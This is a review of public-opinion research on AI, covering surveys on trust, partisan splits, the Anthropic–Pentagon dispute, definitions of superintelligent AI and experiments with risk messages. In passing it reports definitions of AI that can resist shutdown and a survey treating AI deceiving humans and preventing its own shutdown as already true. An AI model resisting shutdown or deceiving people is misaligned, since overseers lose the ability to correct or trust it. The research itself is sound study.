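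*Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) avoided some of that overlap by using trust in general institutions such as the government, the military and the news media. It analyzed Pew interviews with 32,330 adults in 20 economies from 2019 and 2020, in which 65% of those who gave an opinion called AI good for society. Rice and Wu estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in trust goes with about 36% higher odds of calling AI good. The figure is about 24% for education and 8% for how often people see science news. Pew didn't test knowledge of AI, so education and news are only rough substitutes for it. All the factors together, including which economy people lived in, explained 14% of the variation in opinion.

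Education and trust in science may affect how much benefit people see in AI more than how much risk they see. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey that asked 2,519 US adults to rate the risks and benefits separately. About 48% of both people with a four-year college degree and people with no more than a high school education saw high risks to society. But 28% of the college graduates saw large benefits, compared with 21% of the less educated group. The difference was larger between people with high confidence in science as an institution, 37% of whom expected large benefits, and those with low confidence, 18% of whom did. A single question about whether AI is good or bad would not have shown that these groups were about equally worried.

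In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analyzed a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. Whether respondents had heard of the European Union's planned AI rules depended mainly on whether they had looked for information. Their support for legal requirements for AI depended much more on their politics and on whether they thought the EU's rules were adequate.

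### Political messages without party labels

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran the largest experiment on how political messages about AI affect people with different views. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Each person read either no statement or one of three statements about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and support for the technology, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. Respondents could not continue until they correctly answered questions about the text, so almost everyone who finished had received the message.

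In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The optimistic statement lowered it only among people who were already pessimistic, and the other two raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. The statements therefore moved optimists and pessimists closer together, although Kahan's explanation suggests that a balanced text should push people with different values apart. This isn't a direct test of his idea, because optimism about jobs is not the same as his measures of values.

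The effects also did not differ significantly by political ideology or knowledge of AI. This fits Zaller's model, because the statements named no party and everyone had to read them. But the survey measured AI knowledge only roughly, with one three-choice question about how chatbots work. Only 24% of the control group answered it correctly, compared with the 33% or so expected from guessing.

Battiston and colleagues think their results help explain why parties had not made AI a major issue. Respondents could also choose to support an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org, or none. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points, and people who were still willing to sign became more likely to pick the balanced petition. A politician would therefore gain little by taking an extreme position. However, the pessimistic statement did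 not significantly reduce willingness to sign, so a party that warned about AI might not discourage support in the same way. The experiment also did not test what happens when real parties take opposite sides. In a follow-up about two months later, the groups' policy preferences did not detectably differ.

### A public talk at Harvard

In March 2026, people with very different levels of familiarity with AI risk attended a talk at Harvard University by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He spoke for about 13 minutes on why he expects advanced AI to cause human extinction. A moderator then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, followed by questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event for the probability that AI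 would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%).

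The people who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is what Zaller's model predicts when everyone has to hear a message that some of them already know.

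But Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between familiarity and people's estimates before the talk. If familiar people had changed their estimates less because the arguments had already persuaded them, they should have started with higher ones. The newcomers may have been more worried than most people new to the arguments, since they had chosen to attend an event based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alternatively, familiar people may have already known so many arguments on both sides that one more talk made little difference.

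The study had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the change the talk caused. People may have raised their answers because they knew what the speaker wanted to hear, although the survey was anonymous. Of the 129 people who took the first survey, 40 have no matching second survey, and they may have been less impressed by the talk. The researchers asked about familiarity only after the talk, which may have changed how some people judged their earlier knowledge.

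Organizers of a similar event could hand out seats by lottery and survey both winners and losers a week later. Comparing the two groups would show how the event affected people who wanted to attend. To learn about the wider public, researchers would have to pay a random sample to watch the recording.

### Signs of a party split in 2026

Party cues had little visible effect on general worry about AI in 2025. In a June 2025 Pew survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, so the gap closed after a Republican returned to the White House, much as worry about the budget deficit moved between the parties. Other questions already divided the parties. For example, Tech Brew (2025)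 reports that 54% of Republicans but 36% of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively, though this probably had as much to do with who ran the government as with AI.

In the Annenberg surveys, the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not widen between February–March and June–July 2026. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI was 24 points higher among Democrats than Republicans in the first survey and 22 points higher in the second. The gap in opposition to local data centers fell from 18 points to 15, as opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

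The parties look much further apart when pollsters name politicians in their questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats but 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. This 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues the pollsters asked about.

By September 2026 there was also a partisan gap on a question about AI's risks. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. Pew's earlier survey found a 1-point gap, but it asked a different question, so the two gaps can't be compared directly. In AP-NORC's October poll, Ortutay and Sanders still found concern in both parties about how fast AI was developing.

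Trump's messages plausibly explain some of the disagreement. He opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, and a September Politico poll found that his voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead of other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of all respondents in that poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split over whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind.

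Opinions about AI companies have also become more partisan. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026).

But Republicans have heard conflicting messages. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey in which 44% of voters agreed with Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. They agreed least with a statement by technology investor Marc Andreessen. Voters also have no clear idea which party is better on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a September New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans had a small edge on the issue. One week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. Zaller's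 polarization pattern requires people to know their party's position, and many apparently did not.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A public dispute in early 2026 gave voters much clearer cues. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the AI company Anthropic to give the military broader access to its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Associated Press's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026).

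Two days before the order, Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed on the principles involved. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) found that 81% of each group wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that in the same poll of 1,976 adults, 73% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans said technology companies had a responsibility to set limits on their products. Support for such limits fell when the questions were more specific.

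About two weeks later, Democratic and Republican voters took opposite sides. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports a survey of 1,541 registered voters from March 8 to 12. Democrats sided with Anthropic over Hegseth by 78% to 4%, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. The parties differed by 64 points on whether Anthropic was right, compared with 8 points earlier on whether companies should set limits.

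The question's wording could explain most of that increase. Change Research described the dispute and named Hegseth, so even people who had never heard of it learned which side the administration was on. A Republican could side with Hegseth out of loyalty while still wanting a human to approve every lethal strike. The result shows how people respond to a party cue, but not how many had already seen such a cue in the news.

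Researchers could test whether naming Hegseth and Anthropic creates the partisan gap by including the names in only half of the survey texts, chosen at random. If the gap were just as large without the names, that would mean people already knew about the dispute or disagreed about the principle itself. If the gap appeared only with the names, the survey's wording would have created most of it.

### Whether the most aware people divided first

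To find out who divided first, researchers need to measure the gap between Democrats and Republicans separately among people who follow politics closely and people who don't. Zaller's model predicts a larger gap among those who follow politics closely. Annenberg's published tables give results by party and by use of AI, but not by both together or by political knowledge. Change Research's summary gives only the party totals.

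Some suitable data may already exist. Verasight's *MPSA 2026 Omnibus Survey* (2026), from May, includes questions on party, attention to politics and whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. If the same people answered all three, researchers could make the comparison. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its surveys. If researchers knew how closely those people followed politics, they could check whether attentive supporters of the two parties had moved apart by summer.

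Even these samples may be too small. Suppose researchers split Annenberg's 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans into more and less attentive halves. On a question where about half of each group says yes, the party gap would have to be about 15 points wider among attentive people for the difference to be statistically significant. The survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 21 points. A survey of this size could detect the kind of split the model predicts once party leaders have clearly taken sides, but it would probably miss the smaller differences that appear as a split begins.

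## Choosing the definition of advanced AI that respondents read

A definition helps respondents picture the same technology, but it also gives them something new to react to. If a survey on superintelligence doesn't define the word, some respondents will think of a chatbot and others of a robot from a film. If the survey describes a machine that outperforms human experts, the description may give people who had never thought about such a machine a reason to fear it or want it, which Zaller calls a "consideration".

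The problem affects surveys about present-day AI too. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) suggests that people who worry about AI making decisions may be imagining something much more autonomous than the statistical models in common use. It recommends that researchers vary their definitions systematically to see how much the answers change.

### What people picture without a definition

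Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, tested what "AI" and three related terms meant to Americans. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults in June 2018. Each person saw one randomly chosen term ("artificial intelligence (AI)", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") with no definition, and picked which of ten products used that technology. All ten used AI or machine learning.

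Of the people who saw "AI", 64% picked social robots, 63% virtual assistants such as Siri, and 56% driverless cars. Fewer than half picked Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, or recommendations from Netflix and Amazon. People apparently associated AI more with machines that talk or move than with software that works in the background. Chatbots have probably changed those associations since.

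The choice of term made a significant difference for nine of the ten products, all except social robots. In Zhang and Dafoe's *Appendix C*, compared with people who saw "AI", those who saw "automation" picked about one more product on average, those who saw "robotics" picked about half a product fewer, and those who saw "machine learning" picked nearly the same number.

Carelessness explains some of the low figures. Only 62% of the people who saw "robotics" picked social robots, even though the answer contained the word "robots". People who took an unusually short or long time on the survey were more likely to miss such obvious answers, and they would probably skim a definition too.

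This experiment measured what people thought the words meant, not whether they liked the technology. In another experiment in the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked people whether they agreed that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management, choosing the term at random. Overall, 82% agreed, and the groups' average answers differed by less than a tenth of a point, which could easily be chance. A different word can therefore change what people picture without changing their opinion. However, this question was unlikely to detect a difference in opinion, because people who love robots and people who fear them can both want careful management.

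### Ability and danger in published definitions

The same survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which Zhang and Dafoe defined as machines that can do almost all of today's economically relevant tasks "better than the median human (today) at each task". They asked respondents to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for humans, such as serving on a jury.

This definition describes only the machines' abilities, not their goals, who controls them or what could go wrong. However, many readers find "median" and "economically relevant" hard to understand. Also, if a pollster reuses the text years later, "today" will refer to a different set of tasks.

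The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, used longer descriptions of advanced AI in a 2025 survey. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, recruiting them by text message and from online panels. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarizes the results, and *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) gives the full wording.

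Respondents read that "expert-level AI" consists of autonomous systems that pursue complex goals and perform as well as skilled human experts. Seven examples followed, including diagnosing patients, teaching university courses and running a company's strategy for years. "Superhuman AI" was described as far exceeding the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. Its examples included strategic planning that can outmaneuver human organizations, and AI systems that design even better AI systems. Both descriptions ended with a statement that supporters expected benefits and critics warned of risks.

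A year later, Bryson Gillette used a much shorter definition in a survey of 1,000 registered voters. It described superintelligent AI as outdoing people at almost everything, such as research, strategy and persuasion (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Of these voters, 58% opposed companies building such AI.

Politicians also write definitions. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. The news site Common Dreams describes the banned systems as ones that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down.

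| Term | Ability | Danger or weak human control |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (Zhang and Dafoe, 2018) | Better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | None |
| Expert-level AI (Future of Life Institute, 2025) | As good as skilled experts at a wide range of tasks | "Autonomous", "independently pursue", "without human guidance", "significant risks" |
| Superhuman AI (Future of Life Institute, 2025) | Far better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks | "Outmaneuver human organizations", rapid self-improvement, "extreme risks" |
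| Superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026) | Smarter than humans at nearly everything | None directly, though "strategy" and "persuasion" may suggest power over people |
| Superintelligent AI (Sanders–Casar bill, Common Dreams) | Surpasses human cognition | Can resist shutdown |

The two columns are sometimes hard to separate. An AI system that completes a research project by itself has to act without constant guidance, so a definition that left out all autonomy would describe a different technology. One practical test is whether people who want to build the technology would accept the description. A company might well advertise a system that works "without human guidance", but not one that resists shutdown, which hardly anyone would support building. A pollster who used the bill's description as a definition could not tell opposition to very capable AI from opposition to AI that nobody can turn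 off.

People can worry about the dangers of advanced AI even when the definition they read does not mention them. In the 2026 survey that Mousicos describes, 61% of voters thought that humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI, although the definition did not mention control. The question about control may have prompted some of these worries, but people evidently needed little prompting.

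### What else the 2025 descriptions told people

The Future of Life Institute told its respondents what the two systems could do, and also that several companies, including Meta and OpenAI, had said they intended to build superhuman AI. This was probably news to many of them, since 44% of Americans in a poll by the research company Public First said they had not known that superintelligence was a goal of leading AI labs. Naming the companies may also have led people's feelings about Meta or OpenAI to affect their answers.

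Respondents also read that many AI researchers think expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks. This is a forecast, and a person could reject it while accepting the definition of superhuman AI.

The survey then asked people to rate reasons for and against developing each system. For expert-level AI, 83% said curing diseases was a good reason to develop it, and 64% said the possibility that systems would pursue their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to. For superhuman AI, 66% said possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop it. Bryson Gillette presents these ratings before the results on whether to develop the systems. If the questionnaire followed the same order, people had already considered 13 reasons about expert-level AI and 12 about superhuman AI before giving their overall view. Their answers would then show what Americans think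 after reading these reasons, which may differ from what they thought before the survey.

Fifty-seven percent of respondents thought expert-level AI should never be developed (17%) or should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable (40%). For superhuman AI, 64% gave one of these answers, including 30% who said never. According to the Future of Life Institute, only 5% wanted either system developed as quickly as possible.

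Respondents who scored higher on Bryson Gillette's 16 questions about what AI can already do were more cautious. Among high scorers, 71% wanted expert-level AI stopped or delayed until proven safe, compared with 45% of low scorers. But the score partly measures worry, because the correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who distrusts AI is more likely to believe these things whether or not they have read about them. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were less cautious, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

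High scorers also barely distinguished between the two systems, with 71% wanting to stop or delay expert-level AI and 72% superhuman AI. Among people with moderate scores, support rose from 58% for expert-level AI to 64% for superhuman AI. The people who knew most may have thought expert-level AI was already dangerous enough, or expected it to lead to superhuman AI anyway.

### Testing whether definitions change understanding

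FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports a test of five definitions of AI. FrameWorks, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, recruited 250 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly gave each person one definition. All five described AI as a way to find patterns or connections in large amounts of data. One added that AI lacks human-like awareness or consciousness, and another that it cannot make meaning or predictions as humans can.

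Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading their definition, with unrelated questions in between. By FrameWorks' measure, their understanding improved on average, and 21% (about 50 people) said their understanding had changed. The plainest definition and the one that said AI is not conscious worked best. After reading them, people focused less on AI as a sentient being and more on its use of data.

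Everyone in the pilot read a definition, so FrameWorks could not check whether people would have improved just by answering the same questions twice. One of the nine statements, "AI is designed to search for patterns in data", nearly repeats the definitions, so agreeing with it may show only that people remembered what they had just read. None of the statements measured whether people supported or feared AI.

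In a later survey of 1,557 US adults, FrameWorks randomly assigned people to read one of six texts or to a control group that read nothing. Two of the texts were only definitions, so comparing those groups with the control group could have shown whether a definition alone changes support for AI policies. However, FrameWorks' methods supplement gives no results for the two definition groups.

FrameWorks does give results for longer texts, from a survey of 3,379 people. Two of these texts began by denying that AI is conscious and then explained how people design, test and use it. Their readers agreed less than the control group that AI can work without humans, by about 4% and 6%. These differences are small for groups of roughly 225 people, and FrameWorks compared 14 texts on many questions, so it would probably have found some differences by chance. The design also can't separate the effect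 of the definition from that of the explanation that followed.

FrameWorks published this work in 2026 but says the surveys ran between July 2022 and March 2023, when few people had much experience with chatbots. Its definitions would also be a poor choice for a survey on advanced AI because they describe AI as a tool for analyzing data, which makes loss of control sound far-fetched before respondents are asked about it.

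### Human-like language and the "Doomsday" packet

Critics often say that verbs such as "think" and "decide" mislead the public about AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, by Betty Li Hou and colleagues, tested this claim with much longer texts than surveys normally include. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited US participants on Prolific and randomly assigned each a packet of articles. Four of the packets were seven or eight pages long, and each described either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (such as Netflix's) in either humanizing or neutral language.

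The facts stayed the same in both versions. For example, one packet said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet, called "Doomsday", contained unedited excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks, including a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons.

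| Packet | People in the analysis |
|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 |
| Language models, neutral wording | 162 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 |
| Recommendation systems, neutral wording | 190 |
| Doomsday | 97 |

Of the 900 people who took part, 815 passed a reading test. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control, whether AI will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. These questions produced 13 measures.

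Hou and colleagues analyzed the results with Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely the data are if there is a real difference than if there is none. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favored no effect of human-like language on 12 of the 13 measures. The evidence was inconclusive on the other measure, whether AI would match or surpass human teachers.

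The results for each technology alone were less decisive. For language models, seven measures favored no effect, five were inconclusive, and the question about teachers gave weak evidence of an effect. For recommendation systems, ten favored no effect and three were inconclusive. A small effect could still exist, or an effect could build up over years of reading about machines that "think".

After reading the Doomsday packet, people were more negative about AI's impact on society (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favor of a change) and less confident in safety testing (with a Bayes factor of 37). A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not how far opinions moved. Views on the responsibility of users and developers, and on AI replacing human work overall, showed little or no change. Results for the other measures, including loss of human control, were inconclusive.

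The change in views on society is more convincing than the change in views on safety testing. The researchers asked the same question about society before and after the packet, but they asked different questions about safety testing. If the later questions were harder to answer positively, measured confidence would have fallen even if the packet had contained no warning. The analysis compared people in the Doomsday group only with their own earlier answers. Comparing their changes with those of people who read a neutral packet would have dealt with this problem.

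Participants also described a chatbot conversation in their own words. They used more human-like language after reading the Doomsday packet than before. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, lower than the 2.9 they call weak elsewhere in the paper.

These results suggest paying more attention to the facts and forecasts in a definition than to whether it says a machine "decides" or "produces an output". Neutral verbs are still a sensible choice because they have no drawback, but readers will probably respond to an alarming claim even when it is written in careful technical language.

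### The gap between AI and advanced AI

Zhang and Dafoe asked the same people whether they supported developing AI in general and whether they supported developing high-level machine intelligence.

| | AI in general | High-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 41% | 31% |
| Oppose | 22% | 27% |
| Neither | 28% | 29% |
| Don't know | 10% | 12% |

Support exceeded opposition by 19 percentage points for AI in general but by only 4 for the more advanced system. On a five-point scale, average support was 0.24 points lower for the advanced system, with a margin of error of 0.04. The two answers correlated at 0.61, so people who supported AI in general tended to support the advanced system too.

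The same people answered both questions, so differences between groups of people cannot explain the gap, and chance is very unlikely to. But Zhang and Dafoe did not randomly assign the definitions, so the gap does not show that people object to greater ability.

The two definitions differed in more than ability. Before answering about AI in general, people saw five of its current uses, drawn at random from a list of 14 that included translation and diagnosing disease. The definition of high-level machine intelligence listed no beneficial uses, and its mention of economically relevant tasks may have made people think about losing their jobs. But only the definition of AI in general included the ability to act without explicit human instructions. If autonomy worries people, that difference would have narrowed the gap.

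Other parts of the survey may also have affected the answers. The survey included questions about surveillance, cyberattacks and an arms race with China, and people who had just thought about these may have been less willing to support a more powerful technology. Some may also have assumed that two similar questions called for different answers.

Two random assignments in Zhang and Dafoe's survey could help to measure such influences. Respondents were randomly assigned to see or not see disease diagnosis among the five uses, so researchers could compare support for AI between the two groups. At the start of the survey, 573 people rated the harmful consequences of AI as one of five randomly chosen global risks. If they later supported AI less than the other respondents did, even a brief mention of danger early in a questionnaire can affect later answers.

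The Future of Life Institute's results have the same limitation. The share who wanted a system stopped or delayed rose from 57% for expert-level AI to 64% for superhuman AI, and the share who said "never" rose from 17% to 30%. But respondents read about expert-level AI first, and the critics' warning changed from "significant risks" to "extreme risks". A survey could better isolate the effect of the definition by randomly giving each person one description and keeping the risks, benefits, companies and examples as similar as possible.

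Comparing different surveys is even riskier. Opposition to high-level machine intelligence was 27% in 2018, and opposition to superintelligent AI was 58% in 2026. Between the two surveys, AI became much more capable and far better known. The later survey also asked about a system that outperforms humans in general, not just the median human, specified that companies would build it, and included only registered voters. Nobody can tell from the two percentages how much each of these changes contributed to the difference.

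### One question in three versions

Suppose a researcher asks survey respondents, "Do you support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI?", with "not sure" as a third option. The researcher randomly varies only the text that respondents read before the question.

| Version | Text before the question | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined | None | Reaction to the phrase, whatever people think it means |
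| Neutral | "Superintelligent AI would do better than the best human experts at almost all mental tasks, such as scientific research, business planning and writing software." | Reaction to the described ability, including hopes and fears that people already had |
| Loaded | The neutral text, followed by "Humans might not be able to control it or shut it down." | Reaction to the ability and the warning together |

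If 50% of respondents opposed superintelligent AI in the undefined version, 55% in the neutral one and 70% in the loaded one, the definition would have raised opposition by 5 points and the warning by another 15. The researcher would need about 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point effect, but only about 175 per group for the 15-point effect. A researcher who ran only a small pilot could therefore detect the effect of the warning and wrongly conclude that the definition made no difference.

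The undefined version is best for predicting how people will react to a headline that uses the word without explaining it. The neutral version gives the best estimate of opinion on the system itself. The loaded version shows how opinion might respond to a warning that nobody contradicts. Reporting its 70% as the share of the public that opposes superintelligent AI, without mentioning the warning, would be misleading.

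Even in the neutral version, the choice of examples could sway respondents. Mentioning a cure for cancer would make the technology sound more attractive, and mentioning the planning of a military campaign would make it sound more dangerous. The researcher could follow Zhang and Dafoe and draw the examples at random from a longer list, then check whether any of them changes the answers.

The warning may have little effect because respondents already assumed that humans would lose control, as most voters did in Bryson Gillette's 2026 survey, so a small effect doesn't show that they are unconcerned about it. The researcher can check by asking everyone how much control they expect humans to keep. That question has to come after the main one, because asking it first would raise the possibility of losing control with respondents who read the neutral version.

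## Testing the effect of warnings and reassurances

A short article about the dangers of AI can noticeably change what people expect from the technology, but usually changes their support for regulation much less. Articles about its benefits often have weaker effects, though not on every question. In the largest set of experiments, reading about catastrophe did not reliably make people less concerned about the harms AI causes today. Campaigners still disagree about whether to warn of extinction or of everyday problems, partly because researchers have mostly measured what people think after reading a warning and rarely what they do.

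### From one sentence to a full article

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested very short messages. In March 2020 they surveyed 1,936 US adults from a nationally representative panel. Everyone read a definition of AI and was then randomly assigned to read one of two further sentences, both or neither. The "social progress" sentence said that AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. The "Pandora's box" sentence said that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity".

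The researchers also randomly varied the pictures next to the text. People saw virtual assistants (Alexa and Siri), friendly-looking household robots, villains from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or no picture. They then said whether they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores for more support of AI.

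| Text | Average support for AI (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |
| Neither sentence | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

The only statistically significant difference was between the two one-sided texts. It was 0.18 points, or about a sixth of the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. Neither sentence had a significant effect compared with no sentence, but either could still have had a small one. With just under 500 people per group, the study had at best about a one in three chance of detecting a true effect of 0.09 points.

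Pictures alone made no significant difference, but they did in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) when people read about social progress with pictures of Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) when they read about Pandora's box with pictures of the film villains. These were the two most extreme of 16 groups of about 120 people each, so the true gap is probably smaller.

Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen expected more detailed texts to have larger effects. In May 2024 they gave some US adults a mock news article of just over 400 words about either the benefits or the risks of AI. Both articles covered topics such as health care, jobs, public safety and education. On education, for example, the positive article promised personalized teaching, while the negative one warned that students might stop learning to write. A control group read only a one-sentence definition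 of AI.

The negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, and the positive article raised them by 0.40. Support for developing AI further fell by 0.67 points after the negative article and rose by 0.24 after the positive one. The negative article also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation, but only by 0.21 points. The positive article did not significantly change how important people thought regulation was.

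These effects are much larger than those Bingaman and colleagues found, but the longer text may not be the only reason. ChatGPT came out between the two studies, and Palm's articles described specific harms and benefits, while the earlier sentences were vague. Each article also made so many arguments that nobody can tell which ones changed people's minds.

Uneven exclusions may also have skewed the results of Palm's experiment. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and this rule could not affect the control group, which had no article. The final analysis included 1,330 people in the control group but only 829 and 877 in the article groups. If the three groups started out equal in size, the article groups lost at least a third of their members. Careful readers may differ from careless ones in their opinions of AI, so some of the measured effect could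 come from this difference between the groups. Giving the control group an unrelated article with the same 30-second minimum would have made the groups more comparable.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Some critics object to warnings about extinction because they think the warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. This claim is known as the distraction hypothesis. *Nature* made the argument in a 2023 editorial that called on people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Some critics add that the focus on distant dangers suits technology companies.

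Some members of the public also see these problems as competing. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at people who rejected a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The most common reason, which 36% gave, was that other priorities mattered more. Many mentioned climate change.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis in three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants from the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 from the United States.

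Participants in three groups each saw five news headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about catastrophic risks, another's about present harms and the third's about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the three sets would differ in topic but not in style.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

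| Rating of present harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the 0.18-point increase was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. The 0.42-point drop, the only result that fits the distraction hypothesis, narrowly missed significance. The third experiment was larger and found no such drop, so the drop was probably a fluke. People in the third experiment considered present harms more likely than catastrophes, whichever headlines they had read.

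The increase in the first experiment suggests that one worry about AI can even add to another, as the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues. Someone who reads that AI might escape human control may also become more likely to believe that it spreads misinformation.

However, these experiments don't test all of the critics' concerns. A survey respondent can rate two dangers 9 out of 10, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Warnings about extinction could therefore crowd out other problems in politics even if no individual reader became less concerned about them. Hoes and Gilardi's first two experiments included a ranking question, which forces people to put one danger ahead of another, but the published article focuses on the ratings. Hoes stated the conclusion cautiously when the University of Zurich announced the study,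 saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

### Perceived probability, worry and support for policy

Hoes and Gilardi asked people what AI was capable of, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. They didn't ask how worried people were, so the results don't show that warnings make people more worried. The question about capability was also ambiguous, because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Someone could be sure that AI is capable of causing a disaster and still doubt that it ever will. The researchers noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

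A warning can have effects of different sizes on people's estimate of a danger, their worry about it and their support for action. Someone whose estimate of the chance of extinction rises from 1% to 3% may feel no more afraid. Someone else may be terrified but oppose regulation because they distrust the government.

Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment, done for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, in which 1,200 Americans answered questions about several of these outcomes. Some read no article, and the rest read one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The frightening article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasized promising ways to reduce them, and the mixed one began with fear and ended with hope.

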